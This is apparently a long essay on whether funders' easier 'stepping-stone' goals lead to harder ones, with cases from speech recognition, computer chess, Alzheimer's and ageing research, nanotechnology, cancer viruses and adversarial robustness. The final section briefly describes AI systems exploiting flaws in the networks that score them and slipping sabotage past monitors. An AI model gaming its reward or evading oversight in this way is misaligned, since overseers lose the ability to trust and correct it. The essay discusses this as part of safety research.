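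It is hard to say how much credit DARPA deserves. In AI Magazine, Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman count ten important DARPA programmes over 40 years and attribute their success to ambitious numerical targets, steady money and the common tests, though both men helped to run or supply those programmes. IBM worked on speech throughout, and computers would have become faster anyway. But a company has less reason to give its recordings to rivals or pay a neutral agency to mark everyone's work, so DARPA's money is most likely to have made a difference through the shared data and tests.

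### Why researchers compared chess to fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time at a physics institute to play chess. He said chess was the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies because a thousand fit in a bottle and a new generation takes a week or two. Elephants would have been more useful to improve, but studying them would have taken much longer.

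Chess seemed to have similar advantages. It has exact rules and a clear winner, and most people thought playing it well required intelligence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, adds that players already had a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, books of recorded games to test programs on, and a rating system that could show small improvements.

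Chess is a purer test than the speech programme of whether methods carry over, because researchers mostly chose it themselves and no single patron made it a first stage. Still, the comparison of chess to fruit flies clearly expresses the hope behind stepping-stone funding, and chess had almost everything a funder could want in a tractable problem.

### How one search method took over

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play chess. One was to look at every possible move for a few turns ahead. The other was to pick out promising moves, as people do, and look further ahead only at those. Shannon preferred the second, and expected programs of the first kind to be slow and weak.

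The first kind uses a method called minimax. The program lists the possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, then scores each final position, for instance by giving 1 point for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best available move. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has one reply that leaves White 3 points ahead and another that leaves White 5 points behind. After B, Black's two replies leave White level or 1 point ahead. Black would choose the reply that is worst for White, so A scores −5 and B scores 0, and White should play B.

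A player has about 38 legal moves on average, so there are 38⁴ (about 2 million) positions four turns ahead. Programmers found ways to skip many of them safely, and faster computers could search the remainder. A minimax program played better on a faster machine, even if nobody had learned anything new about chess or thinking. It was also simple enough for amateurs to adjust, and in 1976 one programmer fitted a working version into 1,024 bytes of memory. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the main American computer tournament in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

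Winning became the goal of computer chess research. Cuts to AI funding in the 1970s encouraged this by making visible success more valuable, as did a $100,000 prize, announced in 1980, for beating the world champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second on hardware that included 480 custom-made chess chips. IBM took the machine apart soon afterwards.

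John McCarthy, another founder of AI, reviewed the history of computer chess a few weeks later in *AI as Sport* (1997). He complained that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three human abilities that chess programs had dropped or never acquired. People ignore most moves without examining them. They recognise that a move that failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one. They also divide the board into regions and think about each one separately, which the programs had never done.

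McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide to show what was missing. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a minimax program couldn't search deeply enough. He blamed the same gap for the weakness of programs for the board game Go, which he thought nobody could play well without dividing the board into regions. A Go position can also have up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, so even a computer has to leave most of them unexamined.

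McCarthy recalled telling a DARPA manager in the 1970s that a student's program for finding checkmates would help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked the student not to mention DARPA's support in his dissertation. A funder who is embarrassed by an easy problem is unlikely to insist that people study it for what it can teach about harder ones.

Ensmenger agrees that chess research produced little theory, and argues that it drew the whole of AI away from more productive questions. The second claim is less well supported than the first, because DARPA was also funding work on speech, vision, language and robots in the same decades, so chess did not stop other research. But it took up the time of some very able people, and its fame may have given the public and some researchers a mistaken idea of what progress would look like.

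### Block worlds

Other researchers worked with simplified worlds instead of games. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, then a student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that let users type questions and instructions about coloured blocks on a simulated table. A user could tell it to put one block on another, ask why it had moved something, or refer to a block as "it". SHRDLU usually interpreted these inputs correctly, and it looked like an impressive start on understanding language.

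SHRDLU worked because its block world was so small. Winograd could write rules for every kind of object and action in it, and the program kept an exact record of where everything was. A program that could discuss a kitchen would also have needed rules about heat, hunger, broken plates and why people apologise. Researchers never found a practical way to write down enough of these rules, and Winograd later gave up on the approach. SHRDLU is one of the clearer examples of what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.

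Planning also became harder because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. Three different blocks can stand on a table, singly or in towers, in 13 ways, five blocks in 501 ways, and ten in almost 59 million. A program that plans by trying out arrangements may therefore do well in a demonstration with five blocks and be useless with twenty.

Some methods did survive. SRI's robot Shakey, which moved around specially prepared rooms, led to a planning system called STRIPS. It describes an action by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. To put block A on block B, for example, the robot must be holding A, and the top of B must be clear. Afterwards A is on B, and the top of B is no longer clear. The same format works for loading a truck, so it could be carried over to larger settings more easily than a program filled with facts about a small one. The National Research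 Council lists STRIPS among SRI's lasting achievements, although its funder had by then come to expect something more practical.

### What games contributed later

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, thought that critics of computer chess research were impatient. In a 1981 interview quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki (*Artificial Intelligence at CPW*), he called the study of computer chess the most important scientific work then in progress. According to the wiki, he replied to critics that fruit-fly breeding had led to genetic engineering only after a long delay, and that chess would likewise lead to later kinds of engineering.

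He was partly right. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good outcomes, to train a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves. The program then searches only the moves that look promising. Shannon had preferred this approach in 1950, and it examines far fewer positions than a conventional chess program does. After AlphaZero's results, Kasparov wrote that chess still had a role as a laboratory for studying thought. Ensmenger had written that computer chess had "no such second act" as fruit flies had in genetics, but AlphaZero looks very much like one.

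However, the new ideas in AlphaGo came from deep learning, the use of large neural networks, rather than from the minimax tradition. The Computer History Museum treats AlphaGo's victory as an illustration of the rise of deep learning, which was already improving speech recognition several years earlier. Research on games therefore gained at least as much from research on perception as it contributed in return, and Go mattered because minimax methods failed on it.

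Part of this work has since moved beyond games. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in detail in 2025, applies AlphaZero's way of learning to mathematics. A program that checks formal proofs replaces the rules of the game, and the system earns a reward when its proof is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train its R1 language model in 2025. Its researchers reported, however, that a search modelled on AlphaZero's had not given steady improvement, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. Learning from a clear reward has carried over well to tasks where a computer can recognise success, but the search has carried over less reliably.

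### Changing the task before the tricks take over

Speech researchers faced a harder kind of speech every few years. A team that had fitted its program to people booking flights would have got little from that work when the test changed to news. In chess, the board and the rules stayed the same for half a century, so techniques that worked only in chess remained useful even as opponents got stronger.

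Computing power was important in both fields, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. In speech recognition, faster computers and larger collections of recordings helped first with sentences read aloud and then with telephone calls. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips and methods for scoring chess positions were no use for work on language. A funder needs to know whether the source of a higher score would still help when the task changes again.

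Chess organisers could have changed the task too. McCarthy wanted tournaments to limit programs to one second a move on identical personal computers, so that people could win only by finding better ideas. According to Ensmenger, some organisers tried small rule changes to discourage exhaustive search, but these had little effect on the field. Dragon Systems had accepted a limit similar to McCarthy's for commercial reasons, aiming for the best recognition that could run in real time on an ordinary desktop computer. This kept its short-term work directed towards a product that took 15 years to build.

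A funder can impose a schedule of increasingly hard tests more easily than researchers can, because each change lowers everyone's scores for a while. The funder has to know which tasks are closer to the real goal, and someone has to be able to score the answers. People could transcribe telephone calls, so researchers could measure progress on conversational speech long before their programs could recognize it well. In alignment, a funder can make the tests harder in the same way only as long as people can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

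## Whether the original goal survived in ageing, nanotechnology and cancer virus research

Critics have complained that American research programmes on ageing, nanotechnology and cancer viruses each lost their original goal, but the three cases differ. Research on Alzheimer's disease took up much of the federal ageing budget while that budget grew. The government's nanotechnology programme left out the molecular machines that had made the word "nanotechnology" famous. The search for cancer viruses did not produce the vaccine its planners wanted, but its researchers and methods later helped to explain how cancers start and to identify HIV.

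### Why the National Institute on Aging needed a disease

Congress created the National Institute on Aging within the NIH in 1974. Its mandate covered the biology, medicine, psychology and economics of growing old. Many scientists had opposed it because they doubted the field had enough good researchers and feared losing their own funding. Zaven Khachaturian, who built the institute's Alzheimer's programme, recalls that grant reviewers used to laugh at applications on ageing (NIH oral history interview, *Khachaturian, Zaven (2022)*).

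Fox (1989), in *From Senility to Alzheimer's Disease*, traces how the institute's first director, the psychiatrist Robert Butler, dealt with this. When Butler arrived in 1976, the institute had little money and no clear focus, and at one time it had as many as 12 research priorities. But campaigners for medical research had known since the 1940s that Congress gave generously to fight named diseases. Butler pointed out that nobody suffers or dies from basic research, and he decided to make Alzheimer's a household word. He called this approach "the health politics of anguish".

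Alzheimer's was then a rare diagnosis because doctors reserved it for people whose dementia began before about 60 or 65. Older patients had "senile dementia", which many doctors regarded as part of ageing. In 1976 the neurologist Robert Katzman argued in an editorial that the two were the same disease. Studies of brain tissue suggested that over half of dementia cases were Alzheimer's. Katzman applied a similar proportion to the number of Americans over 65 with dementia and concluded that Alzheimer's was the fourth or fifth most common cause of death in the country.

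Suppose a town has 5 middle-aged people diagnosed with Alzheimer's and 200 older people with senile dementia. If half of the older group have the same disease, the new definition raises the town's count from 5 cases to 105, though nobody's health has changed. Katzman had scientific grounds for the change, but it was also politically useful. Khachaturian says the institute's staff made a concerted effort to drop the term "senile dementia" because they expected "disease" to appeal more to Congress.

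Butler also wanted a national organisation to lobby for the research. In October 1979 he and the director of the NIH's neurology institute brought seven local groups to Washington, and the meeting led to what is now the Alzheimer's Association. Families wanted help with the cost and strain of caring for people with any kind of brain impairment, while the scientists wanted to concentrate on research into one disease. The scientists largely won, and the San Francisco and Seattle groups left in 1980. That October the newspaper column Dear Abby published a letter from a relative of someone with Alzheimer's, and the new organisation received at least 30,000 letters in response.

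Creating a field took scientists as well as money. In the late 1970s, congressional staff asked Khachaturian whether there were enough scientists to do the work, and he could not confidently say yes. He travelled between laboratories, persuading established neuroscientists to apply. His best argument was a recent discovery that people with Alzheimer's had too little of an enzyme that makes acetylcholine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to each other. Peter Davies, one of the scientists behind the discovery, told Fox that the technology had existed for 12 to 15 years, but nobody had cared enough about the disease to use it. His account is fairly good evidence that Butler's campaign sped up research on Alzheimer's.

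It is less clear that Butler meant research on Alzheimer's to lead to research on the basic biology of ageing. He wanted it to establish the institute's credibility and to correct the belief that old people inevitably become senile, but Fox describes no plan for moving people or money from one to the other once the institute was secure. Alzheimer's was an easier problem only in that Congress would fund it, and researchers have found the disease extremely hard to treat.

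### What Alzheimer's did to the ageing budget

The institute's total budget grew from $19.3 million in 1976 to $70 million in 1980. Fox puts the institute's spending on Alzheimer's at about $4 million in 1976 and an estimated $80 million in 1989, though Khachaturian remembers almost no money for brain ageing as late as 1978. According to *Does NIA Spend Too Much On Alzheimer's?* (Benowitz 1996), work related to Alzheimer's took about $216 million of the institute's $433 million budget by 1995.

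Richard Adelman, who directed a gerontology institute at the University of Michigan, thought this left too little for the basic science of ageing. He didn't blame the institute for carrying out a task Congress had given it. Critics called the change the "Alzheimerization" of ageing. *The Alzheimerization of aging* (1998), a follow-up to the original complaint, acknowledges that some researchers had supported the complaint in letters and interviews and others had rejected it. It puts part of the blame on basic scientists' "traditional political apathy".

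The best defence of Butler's strategy is that Alzheimer's money added to what the institute would otherwise have received, and the figures are consistent with this. In 1995 the institute had $217 million for everything except Alzheimer's, about three times its entire 1980 budget. Consumer prices had risen by about 85%, so the 1980 budget was worth roughly $130 million in 1995 money. Funding for the institute's other work had therefore grown in real terms, even though that work's share of the budget had fallen to half.

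But the NIH's total budget also roughly tripled between 1980 and 1995. Without Alzheimer's, research on other aspects of ageing might have grown just as much, or Congress might have let an unpopular institute shrink. The budgets don't show which would have happened, but they are evidence against the simplest version of Adelman's complaint, that every dollar for Alzheimer's was taken from the rest of ageing research.

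The imbalance became much larger after 2015. According to *Curing Alzheimer's by Investing in Aging Research*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, Congress declined to set aside a fixed sum for Alzheimer's in its 2015 budget because this could politicise the NIH's choice of grants. A year later it earmarked $936 million, and by 2021 the earmark had reached $3.1 billion. Dementia was still among the areas for which Congress directed increases in 2024, when overall NIH funding fell slightly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*.

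The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives' *Realigning for Impact* (2026) puts annual spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias at $3.7 billion and the budget of the institute's Division of Aging Biology at $346 million. The division receives about 8% of the institute's budget of roughly $4.5 billion, and 0.7% of the NIH's. The Alliance campaigns for more research on ageing, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but it concedes that $346 million is an undercount because other institutes pay for relevant work under other headings. For example, a study of how ageing cells contribute to tumours is counted as cancer research.

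Funding for the rest of ageing research still does not seem to have shrunk. If the National Institute on Aging spent the whole $3.7 billion on dementia, it would have about $800 million left for everything else, compared with $217 million in 1995, or about $450 million at today's prices. The true remainder is probably larger, because some dementia money goes through other institutes. The remainder pays for social science and clinical research as well as basic biology.

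The new money attracted researchers from other fields. The institute reported that many of the grants went to people who were early in their careers or new to dementia. From 2018 it also offered one-year supplements to scientists with NIH grants on other subjects, so that they could add a question about dementia to an existing project. This kept the change of topic small, which is sensible given the pivot penalty. It also made it easy to relabel other work as dementia research, since an immunologist might qualify by measuring one more protein. The Federation of American Scientists said in its memo that it thought the agencies were struggling to spend the money efficiently.

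Butler's strategy could work as a stepping stone only if some of these recruits moved on to the biology of ageing, or if their tools helped the people who study it. The tools are more promising, because Khachaturian's programme set up research centres, standard memory tests and a consortium for clinical trials, many of which could also support a trial of a drug that slows ageing.

### How the case for funding separated dementia from ageing

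Khachaturian's original 1978 plan for the programme kept a question about ageing at its centre. Nerve cells can repair themselves, and he thought they could in principle last 120 years. He wanted to know what a nerve cell needs to keep working that long, and he recruited specialists in energy supply, repair and signalling to find out.

But to get the programme funded, he and Butler had to convince people that dementia was a disease and not a result of getting old. Otherwise doctors and politicians would assume that nothing could be done. Khachaturian used to tell a story about a 100-year-old man whose doctor blames age for the pain in his left knee, and who points out that his right knee is just as old and doesn't hurt.

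The story is a good argument against giving up on patients, but it doesn't explain why dementia is so much more common at 90 than at 60. Psychiatric Times' *DSM-5* (2010) criticises the political incentives that favoured defining a separate disease over viewing dementia as part of a spectrum of ageing. It points out that milder mental decline and the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's are both widespread among older people. In 2022 Khachaturian himself listed the relationship between ageing and nerve cell degeneration among the questions nobody had clearly explained. The argument that won the money had discouraged people from treating that relationship as the central question.

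In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists concludes that Congress should let the institute spend its Alzheimer's money on ageing more broadly. It cites a 99.6% failure rate in Alzheimer's trials between 2002 and 2012, and argues that researchers need to understand ageing before they can treat the disease. The memo predates two antibody drugs that modestly slow patients' decline. In the main trial of the first, lecanemab, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo. The disease-specific approach has therefore achieved something, but it did not meet the government's 2012 goal of preventing or effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025.

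The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives now recommends something close to Butler's strategy. It wants joint programmes on ageing and specific diseases, such as heart disease and diabetes, so that each disease institute has a stake in the work. The model is an existing programme on ageing and cancer that receives only about $5 million a year. The Alliance expects disease institutes to protect their own core research when money is short, and considers this the most likely way for such programmes to fail. It therefore wants the ageing institute to house the programmes, and each programme to have its own name and budget line. The Alzheimer's programme at Butler's institute had its own name and budget line, while basic ageing biology had no comparable earmark.

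In ageing research, the original goal has survived, at least on a small scale. In 2009 researchers in a testing programme funded by the National Institute on Aging reported that the drug rapamycin made mice live longer, even when treatment began in late middle age. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $25 million for research on biomarkers of ageing, according to AFAR's *President's FY2027 Budget request includes $25 million for NIA to support Biomarkers*. Such markers, often from blood tests, could let researchers measure whether a treatment slows ageing without waiting decades for data on deaths.

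### Drexler's assemblers and the government's nanotechnology

In nanotechnology, the advocates of the harder goal did not get even a small share of the money. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines called assemblers. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule in exactly the right place, bond it to a workpiece and then fetch the next, whereas ordinary chemists mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions for the reactions they want. Drexler thought assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist" (quoted by Muehlhauser). They could therefore build more assemblers, so a few could become a great many.

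President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, of fitting the contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, and of detecting tumours when they were only a few cells across. The initiative defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work with structures between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre, which included a lot of chemistry, materials science and electronics that was already succeeding. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed an Act that made the programme permanent in law and authorised $3.7 billion over four years. Muehlhauser notes that the initiative largely left Drexler out.

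Two days before the signing, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley had argued in 2001 that assemblers faced two basic problems. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves several atoms moving at once, so a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control them all, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, and there would not be room for them. He also thought the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them in the right place.

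Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would only have to bring two molecules together at the right angle, and ordinary chemical forces would then make them react. Ribosomes in living cells already do something like this when they build proteins one amino acid at a time. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, so if Drexler meant another kind of chemistry, he needed to specify it. Drexler referred to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which analysed rigid machines that work without water.

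Smalley's argument about fingers did not describe Drexler's proposal fairly, but he was right that Drexler had designs and calculations rather than a working device. Drexler's side did have a little experimental evidence. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to attach a single carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. They did this slowly, on a metal surface at a very low temperature, so the experiment was still far from factory production.

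The 2003 Act asked the National Research Council to study whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The council's panel also considered Drexler's approach. It reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing systems might become, and recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally. The panel therefore neither ruled out assemblers nor found a reason to give them a large programme.

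Fear of self-replicating machines, as well as scientific doubt, gave people a reason to distance themselves from Drexler. He had warned in his book that such machines could get out of control, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy made this fear famous in a magazine article. Smalley ended the 2003 exchange by accusing Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children". People who wanted public money for better materials therefore had an interest in showing that their work had nothing to do with self-replicating machines.

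The government did not abandon a harder goal, because its programme never set one. Politicians knew of Drexler's ideas, since Senator Al Gore had invited him to testify in 1992, but Clinton did not promise assemblers and the initiative never adopted them as its purpose. Drexler's supporters, and the donors who had paid for their advocacy since the 1980s, did lose something. They had helped to popularise the word "nanotechnology", and by 2003 it mostly referred to other people's research.

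Those donors might still see an assembler built with methods that chemists and biologists developed for other reasons. Drexler suggested in a 1981 paper that designing new proteins could be the first step towards molecular machines. Protein design has since made great progress, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. This progress came mainly from biochemistry, whose funders wanted medicines and enzymes. So far, though, the new proteins have not led to anything like Drexler's general-purpose factory.

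### The search for a cancer vaccine

The planners of the American cancer virus programme started with what looked like an easier route to controlling cancer. In 1911 Peyton Rous had shown that a virus could give chickens tumours, and researchers later found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice. Vaccines were defeating polio, so if a virus also caused human leukaemia, scientists might be able to prevent the disease without understanding everything that went wrong inside a cancer cell.

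Congress gave the National Cancer Institute $10 million in 1964 to look for such a virus. The effort soon expanded to other cancers and became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its managers borrowed planning methods from military engineering. They charted the steps from finding a virus to proving that it caused cancer and making a vaccine, and contracted laboratories to carry out each step. The programme spent several hundred million dollars but had not produced a vaccine against any human cancer when the institute wound it down around the end of the 1970s.

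By then many biologists disliked the programme. In 1974 a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised it for giving contracts to a small circle of researchers, some of whom had influence over the awards. The committee recommended bringing in more outside scientists to review the work and to do it. The programme's planners, working from a chart, had also assumed that the main scientific question, whether common human cancers were caused mainly by viruses, was settled. If they were wrong, finishing each step on time would not help.

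The programme was much more useful to people studying how viruses and cells work. Many of the viruses it investigated store their genes as RNA, whereas animal cells store theirs as DNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered that these viruses, now called retroviruses, carry an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, that copies RNA into DNA. The copy then becomes part of the infected cell's genes. The programme's staff had helped Baltimore obtain mouse leukaemia virus for his experiment. The programme's large stocks of purified virus were a shared resource, like the recordings DARPA provided to speech researchers.

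The enzyme also gave researchers a new tool. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt used it to find out where *src*, a cancer-causing gene in Rous's chicken virus, had come from. They copied the virus's RNA into short, radioactive strands of DNA and mixed these with RNA from a mutant virus that could multiply but had lost *src*. Most of the strands matched the mutant's RNA and stuck to it, so the researchers could remove them. The leftover strands, which corresponded to *src*, stuck to DNA from healthy chickens.

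Uninfected chickens therefore had a version of the gene. The virus had evidently picked it up from a bird's cell long before. This suggested that cancer could begin when radiation or a chemical, for example, damaged one of a cell's own genes, and researchers soon found related genes in people. The rapid growth in oncogene research that Fujimura traced followed from this discovery. Varmus and Bishop had a contract from the virus programme but also ordinary research grants, so only part of the credit belongs to the programme.

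Some of the same people and methods were ready when AIDS appeared in 1981. The programme had supported Robert Gallo's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute, where researchers had discovered a growth factor that kept human T cells, the immune cells that AIDS destroys, alive outside the body. In 1980 the laboratory had also reported the first known human retrovirus, which causes a rare leukaemia. Early in 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi and colleagues in Paris used the growth factor to culture T cells from a patient's lymph node, and tested the fluid every few days for reverse transcriptase. When the enzyme appeared, they knew they were probably dealing with a retrovirus, which turned out to be HIV. Gallo's group then helped to show that the virus caused AIDS and to develop a blood test.

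Barré-Sinoussi had worked on mouse retroviruses at the National Cancer Institute in the mid-1970s, so skilled researchers as well as methods moved from cancer virus research to AIDS. The first AIDS drug, AZT, works by blocking reverse transcriptase. If AIDS had appeared in 1961, doctors would have had no enzyme test and no way to grow the cells, and might have taken many more years to find the cause.

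No planner in 1964 could have known about AIDS, so the cancer virus programme's contribution to AIDS research was a spillover, exceptionally valuable but lucky in its timing. It supports funding good tools and careful biology, but it is a poor reason to expect a failed programme to prove useful eventually, because historians rarely write about failed programmes that had no later use.

The American programme's planners were also right that vaccines could prevent some cancers, although they were largely wrong about which viruses to look for. Infections cause roughly one in eight cancers worldwide. Vaccines against hepatitis B, introduced in the early 1980s, prevent many liver cancers, and vaccines against human papillomavirus, available since 2006, prevent most cervical cancers. But these viruses were discovered mostly through separate research, and neither is a retrovirus, the type on which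 the programme had concentrated.

### Different losses for a patron

A patron needs to respond differently to each of these histories. In ageing, the patron should look at how much money basic biology receives as well as its share of the budget. An advocate of basic ageing biology could reasonably accept a smaller share of a much larger budget, as long as the amount kept growing and the field could still recruit good people. The danger is that everyone has to frame their funding applications around the popular subject, so that a biologist interested in why all tissues age has to present the work as research on dementia.

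Drexler's supporters could get hardly any of the nanotechnology budget, so a larger one did not help them. More money for the wider field may even have hurt them by giving its leaders more to lose from being associated with Drexler. A patron facing this situation would have to pay for the excluded work directly, or find a critic of it who was willing to help design an experiment.

The cancer virus programme's managers pursued its stated aim for years, so goal displacement was not its main problem. The programme failed by their own standard, but it left behind tools and trained people. These were valuable because other scientists could use them to study questions the managers hadn't asked. Zinder's committee wanted to open the programme to more of those scientists, which would have been a good way to increase the chance of such spillovers.

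### When a change of goal is a correction

People who defend a field's new direction can object that "drift" is an unfair word for learning from experience. Researchers often learn that their first goal was mistaken or premature, and a funder who held them to it would waste money. Cancer research is the best example. The *src* experiment gave biologists a specific reason to spend less time looking for an infectious cause and more time on the genes of ordinary cells. The result could have gone the other way. If the leftover strands had not matched DNA from healthy chickens, the case for cancer as an infection would have been stronger and the field's priorities would have been different.

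An equivalent result is hard to find in the other two fields. No experiment before 2003 showed that assemblers could not work. The government reasonably started with materials that chemists already knew how to make. The great uncertainty about assemblers was a good argument against a crash programme, but it was also a reason to fund a few inexpensive experiments, as the National Research Council's panel advised. Leaving the goal out of a large programme was a defensible choice of priorities rather than a correction, because whether assemblers could work was still an open question.

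The shift towards Alzheimer's reflected both scientific evidence and what Congress would fund. Evidence supported Katzman's argument that senile dementia was mostly the same disease as Alzheimer's, and the claim that it was a major cause of death. These were good reasons to spend much more on Alzheimer's, but not reasons to think that basic ageing biology was unpromising. In 1993, when about half of the institute's budget went to Alzheimer's, Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues reported that changing a single gene could double the lifespan of a small worm. The balance of spending after 2015 owed more to what Congress would fund than to any finding that research on ageing had little promise.

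A lack of evidence for the neglected goal also does little to justify the change, because funding affects what evidence exists. According to Davies, scientists could have discovered the chemistry of Alzheimer's in the early 1960s, but hardly anyone was looking. A sceptic in 1970 could have argued against funding Alzheimer's research because there were no promising results, and the same reasoning could limit research on ageing biology or molecular assemblers indefinitely.

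A funder who is unsure whether a change of goal is a correction can keep funding a little work on the old goal, and decide in advance what result would justify expanding or closing it. The mouse experiments on rapamycin used a tiny part of the ageing institute's budget, and they gave the institute a much better reason to take the original goal seriously than another debate about percentages would have.

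## Research on adversarial robustness and its use for alignment

AI safety funders themselves chose adversarial robustness as a stepping stone toward alignment. In the early 2020s, Open Philanthropy paid university researchers to study why image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, make absurd mistakes. It gave AI safety as the reason in its grant descriptions, so there is evidence from the time that it already had the harder goal in mind.

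### Training against the worst permitted change

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as horses and ships. An attacker changes the colours in a photograph of a horse so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it a ship. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, includes for comparison an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly, but none of them after an attacker alters them.

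The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training so that it learns from its mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the objective, which in slightly plainer notation is:

choose θ to minimise the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

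The photograph of the horse has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so *x* is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and *y* is the correct label, "horse". The network *f* turns the numbers into a probability for each of the ten categories, and θ stands for its weights, the millions of settings that training adjusts. δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number. *S* is the set of changes that the attacker may make, usually those that move no number by more than 8. Under that limit, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *L* is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability.

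Suppose the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 for the original photograph. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 0.11. If the worst permitted change to the photograph cuts the probability to 0.05, the loss rises to about 3.0. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.11 and barely changes the weights, while adversarial training uses the worst-case loss for every picture, which in this example forces a larger correction.

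There are too many permitted changes to try them all, so a program works out whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers would increase the loss, shifts each one slightly in the direction that does, and repeats this about ten times without passing the limit of 8. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. The method only approximates the worst case, which later misled many researchers.

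### Why AI safety funders chose this problem

Open Philanthropy gave $1.43 million over three years to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Aleksander Madry's research on "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same phrase for a $330,000 grant to Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, and made a matching one to Dawn Song at Berkeley. It also supported people early in their careers, such as Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford. Including similar grants to the University of Southern California, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a second researcher at Carnegie Mellon, the seven grants totaled about $3.3 million.

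Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the foundation's early work, from 2015, as building institutions and supporting talent pipelines. This account was written later, but the early-career grants are consistent with it.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made a broader case for building a research community early. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. It also argued that safety methods need years of scrutiny, giving the example of Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four-colour theorem, whose flaw went unnoticed for years. A larger community could do more of this checking and could offer regulators solutions that already worked.

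Robustness also suited machine learning researchers, who tend to take up a problem once it has a clear score. Anyone could measure how often a classifier withstood attack. Leading conferences published the results, so students could work on robustness without giving up an academic career. Supporters of this approach argued in 2022 that training researchers would have a more lasting effect than developing any particular defence, because new techniques regularly replace old ones. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method still in use in 2022, but could have trained people who were professors by then.

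Adversarial robustness is relevant to alignment because both subjects concern worst cases. Developers often use one network to score another's outputs, as in RLHF. Training pushes the scored network towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly, so it resembles a search for adversarial examples. A monitor that watches an AI system for sabotage is similarly vulnerable if the system can find out what the monitor misses.

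*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cited successful attacks on superhuman game-playing systems as a reason to doubt that more capable AI would stop making such mistakes anyway, as many people in AI safety had assumed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, had pointed out that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, so robustness measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Developers can tolerate rare mistakes that do little harm and are easy to correct, but a single failure by a monitor could be disastrous.

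### Scores on CIFAR-10 since 2018

Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. These are some of the leading results on RobustBench:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | Adversarial training, by Madry's group |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | A much larger network |
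| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

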